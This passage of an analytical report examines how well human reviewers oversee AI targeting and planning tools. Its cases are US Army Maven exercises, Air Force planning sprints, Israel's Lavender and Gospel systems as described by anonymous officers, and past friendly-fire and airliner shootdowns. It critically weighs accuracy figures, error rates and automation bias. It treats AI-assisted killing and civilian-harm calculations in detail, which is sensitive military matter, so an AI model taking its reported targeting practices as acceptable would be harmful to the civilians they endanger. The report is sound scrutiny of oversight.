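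Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said that month that a "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes in the first exercise, in 2020, and now took less than one. He had joined the corps only in June, according to MeriTalk (2024), so he was repeating the 2020 figure secondhand. Neither report of his speech defines when the timing starts and stops. If it covers only the time target data takes to reach a launcher, the improvement came from connecting computers and is not evidence about human review. If it runs from the first image to the launcher, a person now confirms the target within that minute. Cogbill described the exercise as finding potential targets and then digitally passing them to a shooter, which makes the first reading more likely.

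The most quoted result, which Probasco published in 2024, is that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. She gives no source for the 2,000, and the corps supplied the Maven data. She also does not define "performance", which could mean targets per day, time per target or something else.

The claim has become stronger in later accounts. C4ISRNET wrote that 20 soldiers had managed the same workload, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco now write that 20 people did work that had required 2,000. They date this to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the 2023 and 2024 exercises. The two headcounts may also cover different jobs. Probasco says the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, which might include people who supported it from elsewhere. Her figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, though at least 21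 companies worked on the software. A large reduction in labour is plausible, but the 100-to-one ratio is rough, and nobody has published how many wrong targets either cell approved.

The figure of 80 targets an hour also comes from Manson's Bloomberg article. An officer in the corps estimated that he could sign off on that many with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This is one man's estimate of his own speed, and it doesn't include a count of his mistakes. It is still useful because it is about approval, while the figure of 743 minutes may not be.

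Probasco presents 1,000 decisions an hour as a goal for firing units, not a result, while C4ISRNET describes the goal as one commander processing that many. Thirteen officers could share the work if each approved 80 targets an hour, the rate one officer estimated to Manson. A single commander would have to approve targets more than 12 times as fast as that officer.

The December 2025 round put less emphasis on the targeting cell. The Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* describes a rocket-launcher unit that practised loading onto aircraft, driving off and firing quickly, using target data received through Maven. Other troops used radars to track helicopters and drones. The official account includes no error rates. A warrant officer who works with imagery and took part in the exercise liked that it had no "defined timelines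 or deliverables". That freedom helps participants try new ideas, but it makes the rounds hard to compare. The corps planned to take the series to Japan in 2026.

### How often Maven identifies objects correctly

The best-known accuracy figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg article, which reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. The software did worse outside desert settings, which made up much of its training data. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, says that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

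The 84% measures how well people recognise objects, not how often they reject the software's mistakes. Analysts may do worse once they have seen a label, as radiologists did when a mammogram came with a wrong rating. If analysts look only inside the yellow boxes, they will also miss any tank that the software missed, even though they recognise objects better than it does.

Some soldiers told Probasco's team that changing weather had degraded an algorithm's performance, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that operators switched off algorithms when their accuracy dropped. This is some of the best evidence from the exercises that people used their own judgment. However, a failing tool is easier to catch than a single error by a good one, because the operator sees many strange labels and has many chances to notice the problem.

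These accuracy figures are old, and there seem to be no newer public ones. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the 20-person result, but gives no percentage. Cogbill said that testers check the algorithms every 90 days against a 2020 baseline, so the military probably has a detailed record of how accuracy has changed. The figures that reach the public are about volume, such as the fivefold gain from language models that an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency described to Manson, and they don't show whether accuracy has improved.

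### Machine-made plans in the Air Force's experiments

In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's job, and military crews then try it in a simulated battle. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first sprint, in April 2025. The Royal Australian Air Force, summarising one sprint, says AI let people deal with twice as many problems and produced three times as many solutions, without lowering quality.

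The second sprint, in July 2025, covered choosing a weapon for a target someone had already identified. The third, in September, required whole courses of action, meaning plans for who does what and when. In May 2026, a successor called MASH joined three tools. The first identified objects, the second matched them with available forces, and the third drafted plans.

| Experiment and measure | With software | People alone | Who gave the figures |
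|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, time to produce options | about 8 seconds | about 16 minutes | Maj. Gen. Robert Claude |
| DASH-2, number of options | 10 | 3 | Maj. Gen. Robert Claude |
| DASH-3, time to produce plans | under 1 minute | about 19 minutes | Col. John Ohlund and the Air Force |
| DASH-3, workable plans | 97% (best tool) | 48% | Col. John Ohlund and the Air Force |
| MASH, tasks done in about an hour | 5 or 6 | 1 | Capt. Adam Sochia, a participant |

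Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs these experiments, told The War Zone that some of the software's options in DASH-2 were not viable (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). For instance, it might pair a target with a heat-seeking weapon when the sky was too cloudy for the sensor to work, an example that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* also reports. Breaking Defense (2025) put the software's speed advantage at about 400 times, which is the ratio of time spent per option. The crews spent 320 seconds on each of their three options, and the software spent 0.8 seconds on each of its ten.

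The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more positive and says that the software was about as accurate as people. It also says that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, which suggests that many of the bad options shared one cause. A rule that blocks heat-seeking weapons in cloud would remove such errors more reliably than an officer who has to remember the weather each time, but no comparable rule can identify the people in a truck as refugees.

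Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, checking one company's output would take more than 100 hours. In practice, the software would rank the solutions and a person would look at only the first few. The ranking is therefore very important, because even a reviewer who rejects the top three options depends on the software for the fourth.

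It is unclear whether the crews noticed the unworkable options during the task or evaluators found them afterwards. Human review succeeded in DASH-2 if the crews caught all of these options, but failed if evaluators found them in plans the crews had accepted. The organisers compared people working alone with people using the software, so they may well have the data to settle this.

DASH-3 had the most impressive result, the comparison of 97% with 48% that Nellis Air Force Base published. Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, explained the comparison's limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. Participants received about 20 pages of documents beforehand and often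 forgot or misremembered them. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew.

The winning tool's developers had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% is for the best of several tools, which the Air Force could identify only after scoring them, while the 48% is for the human plans in general. A fairer test would pick the tool in advance or compare it with the best crew. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan units can carry out.

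Even so, review is harder to justify on accuracy alone when the software drafts better plans than its reviewers do. Suppose a crew reviews 100 plans from the best tool, rejects two of the three bad ones and ten of the 97 good ones, and replaces all 12 with its own. At the crews' 48% success rate, about six of the replacements would work. The crew would have caught 67% of the bad plans but left 93 workable plans instead of 97. Experienced planners on familiar problems would do better, and a crew could also replace a rejected plan with another of the software's. But "workable" here means tactically sound, and a tactically sound plan can still kill far too many civilians. That risk is a reason to keep reviewers even if they are worse tacticians than the software.

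DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of MASH was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Errors can compound when three tools are chained, and a test of a single tool cannot reveal this. If each tool were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A reviewer who sees only the final plan might judge it excellent even though the first tool had misidentified the target.

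### Language models on planning staffs

Trials of language models for staff planning have produced less evidence about quality. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action. He accepts that such software can speed up planning and reduce the staff's mental load, but warns against relying too much on what the software can count. His example is the "body count" that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. A model that scores its own plans by ground taken or vehicles destroyed could repeat that mistake much faster.

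War on the Rocks describes the use of an AI tool by an operational planning team, a temporary group of officers and staff assembled to work on one problem. It suggests that some members chose to keep using the tool and got better answers through persistence. That might mean that skill at prompting matters. Self-selection also means that the people who judge such a tool after a month are mostly those who liked it, so their ratings are probably too favorable.

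Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's July 2026 report covers planning tasks beyond targeting, but it has no trial results because the systems it proposes do not exist yet. One proposal covers ammunition supply, because a staff that finds targets faster will use ammunition faster. Maven already holds the list of planned targets. If it also had current data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could keep a draft supply order ready for a commander to review and send. However, units' stock reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate, so a reviewer might approve a delivery schedule that looks sound but includes shells the depot does not have.

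The other proposal, for the air tasking cycle, would leave people to choose weapons and plan individual missions, on the view that software is unlikely to do this reliably. Those tasks are close to what software was given to do in DASH-2. Software would instead collect the information for those choices and schedule the missions afterwards. In the proposal's example, a target needs four missiles of a particular type. The software finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but without the pilots' records it cannot determine whether they are qualified to fire that missile. An officer who sees a complete schedule has little reason to check their qualifications.

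The report also makes a good case that automation would prevent some deadly errors. Headquarters now keep many target lists in spreadsheets, and different commands may hold different versions. If new intelligence moves a building to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's spreadsheet may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A shared, current list would prevent this without relying on anyone to notice the change.

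### The case that people remain in charge

Commanders and developers say that humans remain in control. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that “humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot”. Claude expects that someone will always have to decide, at some point, that an action is right. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, was sceptical beforehand but came to see the software as a solid starting point that did not replace the crew. Manson writes in an extract from her book in Breaking Defense (2026) that supporters also argue greater precision will spare civilians and friendly troops. Critics believe that AI has already led to civilian deaths.

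The exercises support part of the commanders' case, since people did confirm targets, switch off bad algorithms and choose among options. But Cogbill described the person in the loop as an "override if the AI starts to stray", which is a weaker role than approving each target on its merits. An officer whose job is to override will let through any recommendation that looks normal, even if it is wrong.

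To support the rest of the case, the military would have to publish how many wrong recommendations its reviewers caught. Scarlet Dragon would be a good place to test reviewers with planted errors, because the exercise runs several times a year with real staffs and known targets. The Pentagon had planned to demonstrate its priority AI projects by July 2026, but War on the Rocks reports that it missed the deadline and has not said how the projects are progressing.

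Even then, an exercise would not reproduce the harm that approving a wrong target can cause in war. The first Scarlet Dragon targets were an old tank and an inflatable one on an Army base, with no families living nearby, so an officer who approved the wrong one would only have wasted a rocket.

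## Testimony about target approval in Gaza

The most detailed accounts of how officers approve AI-generated targets in wartime come from Israeli intelligence personnel. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, reported their testimony in two investigations that +972 Magazine published with Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister site. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) drew on six officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generates targets. The sources spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects their main claims.

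### What the three systems reportedly do

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people whom the military has marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined these three tools and a fourth, which uses phone signals to monitor how many people have left an area. It found that the tools rely on faulty data and rough approximations.

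According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the Israeli air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks in earlier conflicts, so Israel announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to build up a stock in advance. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the directorate's machine produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas people had once produced about 50 a year. RUSI urged caution about how capable these systems are.

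The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote in a book that people are a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes his vision of having 80,000 targets ready before a war and adding 1,500 each day during it. He also wrote that humans would still make the decision to attack.

Testimony about human review of the Gospel's targets is fairly thin. One source from the targeting directorate told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person looks at each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Neither gave a review time or an error rate. Several of the magazine's seven sources described earlier operations.

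The target package for a home also includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike any target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that a house with that label did not always get approval then. He would have expected a senior commander to be living in a house that did.

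### From a rating to a bombed house

Lavender identifies traits that known militants share and searches for them in the rest of Gaza's population of about 2.3 million. The Unit 8200 commander's book lists possible traits for such a system, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. The software rates almost everyone from 1 to 100, and people choose the rating above which someone counts as a suspected militant. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

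When Lavender rated someone above that day's threshold, an officer checked that the target was male, for instance by listening to the person's voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name at this stage and handled dozens a day. Officers did not have to find out why Lavender had marked a man or look at the raw intelligence behind his rating.

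Reviewers checked the target's sex but approved everything else without scrutiny. They could catch the error if a militant's phone was now in his wife's hands. If he had given it to his son or brother, a male voice would pass, and B. said that errors of this kind were the most common. The check therefore caught almost none of the civilian men whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

An officer next enters the name into "Where's Daddy?" and waits for an alert that the man is home. One source said he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that senior officers did not make such decisions.

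Staff then choose a weapon. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save the more expensive guided ones. The army would therefore not bomb a junior suspect who lived in a high-rise, but it could destroy a house of a few floors with everyone in it.

The strike still has to pass a check on expected civilian deaths. According to the later part of the investigation, which Green Social Thought reprinted, software made the estimate by taking the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, the software counted a house of ten people as five. To save time, the army did not watch the house to see who was there, though it had done so in previous operations.

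This method fails when displaced families move in together. If ten houses held ten people each before the war and half the neighbourhood's residents have left, the software estimates that each house now holds five. But if the remaining 50 people have gathered in two houses, with 25 in each, an officer with a limit of 15 deaths would still approve a strike on either one. One source said that the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

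The check on location could also be out of date by the time of the attack. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family before the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Officers sometimes checked the location again before a strike and sometimes relied on where the man had been a few hours earlier.

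### Which targets and which weeks

The 20-second check applied to suspected junior militants, who made up most of the 37,000. Before the war, the army attacked private homes only when targeting senior commanders. Staff gathered evidence of a commander's role, found his address and worked out when he was there. This was feasible for a list of a few dozen people. After 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank.

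Staff still gave individual attention to the senior commanders they targeted, including an assessment after the strike, but this did not mean fewer civilian deaths. B. said that staff knew they would kill more than 100 civilians when they bombed a battalion commander in December. An officer can carefully verify a target's identity and still approve an attack under a limit that allows many civilian deaths.

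How long the minimal check lasted is less clear. According to +972 Magazine, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, which would be around 21 October. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If both dates were exact, the practice would have ended just as the army authorised it. Another source said staff first tracked several thousand people from selected groups, such as Hamas's special forces, and added everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza.

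By April 2024, sources said the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast transcript from about the end of 2025, Abraham says that, apart from the limit on civilian deaths, checking that the target was male was the only supervision for "many, many months". The testimony fits a practice that began in late October 2023 and lasted at least some weeks, but it does not show that officers approved every target this way throughout the war.

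### Where the 10% error rate came from

Before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They judged that the system had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The sources said the army then told officers to treat Lavender's output almost as an order.

A random sample is a sensible way to estimate an error rate. If 10% of the names in a sample of 300 are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.4 percentage points. On a list of 37,000, that would mean about 2,400 to 5,000 wrongly marked people. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so these figures don't show how many people it killed by mistake.

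The sample measured how often the software and intelligence personnel agreed, but both could have been wrong about the same people. The result also depended on what counted as a link to Hamas. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Officers who accepted the same broad definition would have marked such people as correctly identified.

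A larger problem is that the threshold changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, staff attacked people with lower ratings, and that the system then marked civil defence workers and police officers. If the ratings carry any information, lower ones should contain more errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original threshold produced 20,000 names, of which 10%, or 2,000, were wrong. Lowering it adds 17,000 people with weaker links to Hamas, of whom 30%, or 5,100, are wrongly listed. The error rate for the whole list is now 19%, though people still quote the 10% from the sample.

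The 10% figure also leaves out mistakes at later stages. Lavender may correctly identify a militant, but his phone may now belong to somebody else, or he may have left his house before the strike. The figure does not count relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on the right man, either.

The army apparently had no good way to update the figure. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after an assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Sources said the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time, so officers often did not know whether they had killed the target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published about nine months into the war, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

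### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded to the claims in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of people the military may attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It said its procedures also require an assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, whereas the officers had described fixed limits on civilian harm for whole ranks.

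The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with a sentence missing from the version on the military's own page. In it, the military calls some of the claims “baseless in fact” and attributes others to a flawed understanding of directives and law, without specifying which claims are which. According to Schrader's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (2024), military spokesman Nadav Shoshani said each intelligence target needs approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander.

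Part of the military's denial is hard to reconcile with a public lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the system had helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. Such a system predicts whether a person is a militant, in the ordinary sense of "predicts". The military could mean that the software does not make the final identification, or that its 2023 system was a different one. The officer also stressed that people make the decisions, which supports the military's account.

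The military's and the officers' accounts of review contradict each other less than they first appear to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls them at least partly consistent, because both describe software that gathers and sorts information before a person looks at it. It is less clear what that person does next. The military's statement mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. The two could both be accurate if a headquarters told its staff to skip an independent examination that the directives required.

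The field commander's approval would also add little scrutiny if the intelligence officer had only listened for a male voice and both relied on the same rating.

The military later published its own description of the two best-known systems, first posted in June 2024 (IDF, 2024). It names the Gospel among the tools the military uses and presents its technology as support for intelligence analysts. The existence of such tools is therefore no longer in dispute. To settle how much people reviewed their output, the military would have to publish its records or let outsiders examine them.

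### The Washington Post's account and later reporting

Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the military used the Gospel to quickly refill its bank of targets with hundreds of new ones, so the bombing campaign could continue without interruption. The Post published its investigation in December 2024, and the NZ Herald republished it. The military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. That is roughly four times the daily rate of the 2014 war, though a faster supply of targets is only one possible reason for the increase.

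The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation describes a more orderly approval process than B. does. According to the summary, analysts vet the software's recommendations, and a senior officer then adds them to the target bank. This is compatible with the Lavender testimony, because a bank of buildings and a list of junior militants may have gone through different procedures. The summary also doesn't specify how long the vetting took.

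The summary also hides mistakes in the intelligence that the software processed. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and an internal audit found that the system could not tell such talk from a conversation about fruit. An analyst who listens to the whole call might notice the difference, but one who sees only that a phone has been linked to bomb-making could not. Unit 8200 used the software partly because the volume of intercepts sometimes overwhelmed its analysts.

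The Washington Post also reportedly found that reports to commanders did not indicate whether intelligence came from people or machines. If so, a commander who distrusted software could not tell from the reports when to ask for another check. The commander might also have counted the same evidence twice by treating a machine's conclusion and an analyst's report based on it as separate sources.

Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom Israeli intelligence briefed on its AI in 2021, argues that finding and destroying an enemy's capabilities faster shortens a war and reduces casualties. That may be true of rocket launchers and command posts, but the argument is weaker for bombing junior men at home, whom one of the officers called "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting.

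Abraham's later work has mostly added evidence about the wider campaign. The 2025 podcast mentions an internal intelligence database that his reporting revealed, which implied that 83% of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. Even if accurate, that figure cannot show how carefully officers reviewed Lavender's names, because civilians also died beside correctly identified militants, in strikes on targets that people had found, and from ground fire.

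### How strong the testimony is

The obvious weakness of this testimony is that it is anonymous. Officers who describe classified work have good reason to withhold their names, but readers cannot check what post B. held or whether he saw the work of more than one room. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts. It noted that +972 Magazine had shared them with the Guardian, so the stories in +972 and the Guardian count as one body of testimony.

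Abraham says he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony, and often has four or five. The April article gives enough detail to tell how many officers were sources for some of its claims.

| Claim in the April 2024 article | Officers cited for it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | 4 |
| The army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects | 3 |
| The army bombed a home while the target was out | 3, who witnessed one such incident |
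| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect | 2 |
| A check took about 20 seconds | 1 |

The most famous number, B.'s 20 seconds, has the least support. It is one man's estimate of his own speed, like the American officer's estimate for Maven. Even 40 seconds would be too short to read a target package. B.'s account of what the check involved matters more, and for that the article cites "sources" in the plural, without saying how many.

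The sources disagree about how accurate the civilian casualty estimates were. In the November 2023 article, one source said the army knew exactly how many civilians it would kill in each home. In April 2024, officers said the estimates had little connection with reality. Both could be describing the same target packages. An officer who reads "5" in a file may think somebody counted the civilians, when software multiplied the number of residents on an old list by a guess at the share who had not evacuated.

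Selection bias is harder to assess. Abraham finds sources through chains of introductions, which tend to lead from one like-minded person to another. He also openly looks for evidence of war crimes. Officers who examined every file carefully may have had no reason to talk to him, or may have said little that he wanted to publish. We can't infer from six people's accounts what share of the targeting staff worked as B. did.

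The sources were not all critics of the army. At the extremes, Abraham describes people who feel guilty and people who see nothing wrong with what they did. B. criticised the number of civilians the army was willing to kill, but he defended Lavender and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. People who approve of a shortcut have less reason to invent it than people who want to expose it, so these accounts are some of the strongest evidence in the article.

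Others have corroborated parts of Abraham's reporting. Sophia Goodfriend wrote in the London Review of Books that her own sources had confirmed the wide use of all three systems. According to Abraham, the New York Times later confirmed that the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant. He also says that Microsoft confirmed his reporting on its storage of Palestinian phone calls and cut off Unit 8200's access to the technology. This supports his general reliability, but none of it confirms the 20-second figure.

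Israel's military censor reviews such articles before publication and can order cuts. Its job is to protect secrets, not correct mistakes, so its approval does not confirm that a story is true. Israeli law forbids outlets to reveal what the censor removed, so readers cannot know whether the missing passages would have made the army look worse, as Abraham suspects, or explained some further check.

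Software logs could resolve much of this, because they would show when an officer opened and approved a name and which files he looked at. ProPublica was able to describe Cigna's denials precisely because it had company records of that kind. No comparable Israeli records are public, and RUSI says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives access to its systems. Even full logs would not be enough to determine the catch rate.

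Shany and Shereshevsky had reason to doubt that the evidence of widespread rubber-stamping was adequate. But there is decent evidence that at least some Israeli targeting staff spent some weeks approving junior suspects as targets without examining why the software had marked them.

### An order to skip the check

Kahn and colleagues, who ran the aircraft experiment at West Point, note the view that checks in Gaza were short because commanders had accepted a level of error, not because of individual officers' bias. Most of the testimony supports this. The army found an error rate of about 10% in a sample, then removed the requirement to look at the evidence. One source said that “mistakes were treated statistically”, and that officers were to go ahead even when they did not know whether the machine was right about a particular person.

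B.'s workload also suggests that policy, rather than a lack of time, kept the reviews short. Reviewing 60 names at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes a day. He surely had other work, but he was not short of time in the way that a reviewer with 1,000 recommendations an hour is. The alert that a man had come home was urgent, but staff could have examined the evidence against him days earlier.

The army could have reviewed the whole list more fully, though this would have taken much more staff time. Spending an hour on each of the 37,000 names would take 37,000 hours, or about a month for a hundred analysts working 12 hours a day. Spending 20 seconds on each takes about 206 hours. The targeting directorate had hundreds of staff, though many were presumably busy with other work. The army could also have shortened its list, waited longer or moved analysts from elsewhere, but the sources describe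 commanders who wanted more targets immediately. B. said that superiors shouted at staff to bring them more.

The officer who defended the practice argued that analysts should spend their time on targets who were senior commanders. Checking some targets more carefully than others can be sensible, but this rule set the level of scrutiny by military value rather than by the risk of a mistake. Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so its evidence about them was probably weaker. The army was also attacking them in houses full of relatives. Longer reviews might well have found the most errors among the names that got 20 seconds.

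B.'s defence of Lavender is harder to dismiss because he was comparing it with grieving, angry people who had just lost friends, and who might have made errors more than 10% of the time if they had picked the names themselves. Nobody has published an error rate for the human process. But even if Lavender was more accurate for each name, it let the army target tens of thousands of people whom it could not have identified by hand. For example, a human staff with a 20% error rate and a list of 500 people would wrongly mark 100 of them, while Lavender, with a 10% error rate and a list of 37,000, would wrongly mark 3,700.

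Individual trust in the machine played some part. B. said he and his colleagues checked more at first and stopped after seeing that Lavender was usually right, which is how automation bias tends to develop. He also said the machine's coldness made the work easier. The officer who added 1,200 names to the tracking system apparently did so without an order.

Commanders can suffer from automation bias too. If they knew that 10% of the names were wrong and accepted it, they made a choice about other people's lives rather than overestimating Lavender, and that choice could still breach the legal duty to verify targets. But if they still believed the 10% figure after their staff had lowered the threshold, they relied on Lavender more than its accuracy warranted. Their bias in one decision at headquarters would then have affected every approval below it.

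### Why wary officers might still approve

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky found that Israeli personnel were more wary of targets chosen by a machine than of targets chosen by human analysts, yet B. and his colleagues approved almost every man a machine had marked as a target. These findings are consistent if officers in Gaza were not free to act on their doubts.

An officer in the experiment decides whether to approve a target, while an officer under B.'s protocol decides only whether the voice is male and follows the protocol for the rest. Suppose a group of officers, left to themselves, would approve 90% of targets from human analysts and 75% of those from software. Once they are ordered to approve every man above the threshold, they do so, and the 15-point difference disappears from their behaviour, though they may distrust the software as much as before.

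B.'s account of the early weeks fits this explanation. He said that officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but that the army later settled on checking only that the target was a man. The checking declined after Lavender had passed an official test, while the officers' superiors were demanding more targets. It is impossible to say how much of the decline came from the order and how much from the officers' own growing confidence.

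The experiment also found that participants were most wary when they expected high civilian harm. In Gaza, according to the sources, commanders had already set a limit on how many civilians an officer could kill along with a junior suspect. The officer compared the estimated civilian deaths with that limit and did not have to decide whether killing the man was worth 15 lives. The protocol thus removed the judgment for which Israeli personnel seem most reluctant to rely on a machine.

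Participants in the experiment knew whether a person or a machine had supplied the intelligence. If reports in the real system left that out, commanders further up could not have been warier of targets chosen by the machine than of those chosen by people. Anger may also have mattered, since B. described the atmosphere after 7 October as vindictive.

The explanation could still be wrong. Six officers may have been unusually trusting, or people may claim more caution in an experiment than they show at work. Researchers could learn more by comparing logs from units that had to follow Lavender's list with those from units that could refuse a name. If officers who were free to refuse also approved every name in 20 seconds, automation bias would explain more of what happened. If they opened the files and rejected some names, the order to follow the list would explain more. Either way, a course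 on automation bias would probably have changed little for B., who already knew that his review added only a formal approval.

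## Official and press investigations of US strikes

Official investigators of US strikes can obtain system recordings, target files and interviews with everyone who handled a strike. Nobody outside the Israeli military has such evidence for Gaza. But official investigators usually start from a strike that went wrong, so their findings can explain how a review failed but can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

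### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from recordings of the ship's Aegis combat system that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Fogarty's team thought that stress had probably played a large part, along with a tendency to read the data as signs of the attack the crew expected.

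Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly but did not identify it as an airliner. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen, and the crew had little time to do so. The case therefore only roughly fits algorithm aversion, the label Kahn and colleagues give it because the crew rejected correct output.

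In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their software had misclassified as missiles. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. British investigators found that the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and that the US Army had trained the crew that shot down the Tornado to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

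The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi missile attacks in that campaign. When sorties so outnumber missile attacks, even a very accurate classifier can produce a large share of false alarms. If every sortie passed within view of a battery and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An order to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot losses more likely.

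### Early Maven strikes in Somalia, Syria and Iraq

According to Manson's book, Maven's computer vision reached Somalia's Baledogle Airbase, which US special forces used, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, examines harm to civilians before and after that date. The Intercept co-published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the main figures. The third row of the table is derived from the first two.

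| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
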